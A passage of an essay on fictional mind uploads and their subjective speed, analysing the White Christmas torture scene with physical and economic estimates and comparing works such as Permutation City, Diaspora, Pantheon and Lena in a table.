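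When the police have what they need, an officer sets the copy to experience 1,000 years a minute while the same Christmas song plays over and over. That is about k = 526,000,000, over 500 times the speed in Roache's punishment case. At that rate, the copy would experience nearly three million years in two days. It remembers the crime, although it wasn't present for it. The man who killed somebody is meanwhile in a cell, living at the usual rate.

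The show's writer, Charlie Brooker, has said that Joe both did and didn't deserve his punishment. Brooker took the ending partly from Stephen King's story *The Jaunt* (1981), in which teleportation is instantaneous, but a traveller who is awake lives through something close to eternity on the way. King's story has no computer or villain, whereas Brooker added an officer with a dial who is in a hurry to get home.

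Physical limits would prevent him from doing this. If signals have to cross the emulated brain within a millisecond of its subjective time, a machine at k = 526,000,000 can be only about half a millimetre wide. Even if it were as efficient as a living brain, which runs on about 20 watts, this machine the size of a grain of sand would give off about 10,500 megawatts, the output of about ten large power stations. Hanson guesses that the absolute maximum is a billion times human speed, so the episode's speed is within what he considers possible, but it is hundreds of times the speed he thinks would be cheap.

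### Free for the torturer, expensive for the dead

| Work | Change of speed | Who controls it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City* | k = 1/17 at best, slower or paused for the poor | The original, or whoever pays | The price of computing |
| *Fall* | Slower or faster than life, the same for everyone | The organisations running the machines | Computing supply and the number of dead |
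| *Upload* | Normal speed, then frozen | The company and the account holder | A monthly data allowance |
| *Diaspora* | Hundreds of times faster, or slower by choice | The citizens themselves | Contact with bodies and humans |
| *The Annals of the Heechee* | Far faster, with no fixed figure | Mostly the stored mind | Slow company |
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | Faster or suspended | The digients' owners | The need for human attention |
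| *Pantheon* | Faster, with no fixed figure | Companies and states, then the uploads | Damage to the mind, later electricity |
| *Lena* | Left open | Anyone with the file | Knowledge that goes out of date |
| *Altered Carbon* | Faster under interrogation, paused in prison | Interrogators and courts | None that matters to the plot |
| *White Christmas* | Up to k = 526,000,000 | Matt and the police | None |

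In *Diaspora*, *Fall* and Chiang's novella, a single control can speed minds up or slow them down, but only in *Diaspora* do people set their own speed. Durham has nearly the same power over his Copy, except that his hardware can't go faster than k = 1/17. He can slow the Copy, pause him or run him again, which is roughly what the owner of a digital emulation could do today if anyone had one.

In these stories, the price of running a mind at a given speed depends on what the plot needs. Staying alive in *Permutation City* and *Upload* costs money that the poor don't have, while torture in *Altered Carbon* and *White Christmas* is treated as free. Under Hanson's economics, an hour of torture would cost as much as an hour of retirement, because both take the same amount of computing. Leaving aside memory, the computers that the officer in *White Christmas* uses to torment a copy over Christmas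 could instead keep 526 million people alive at human speed.
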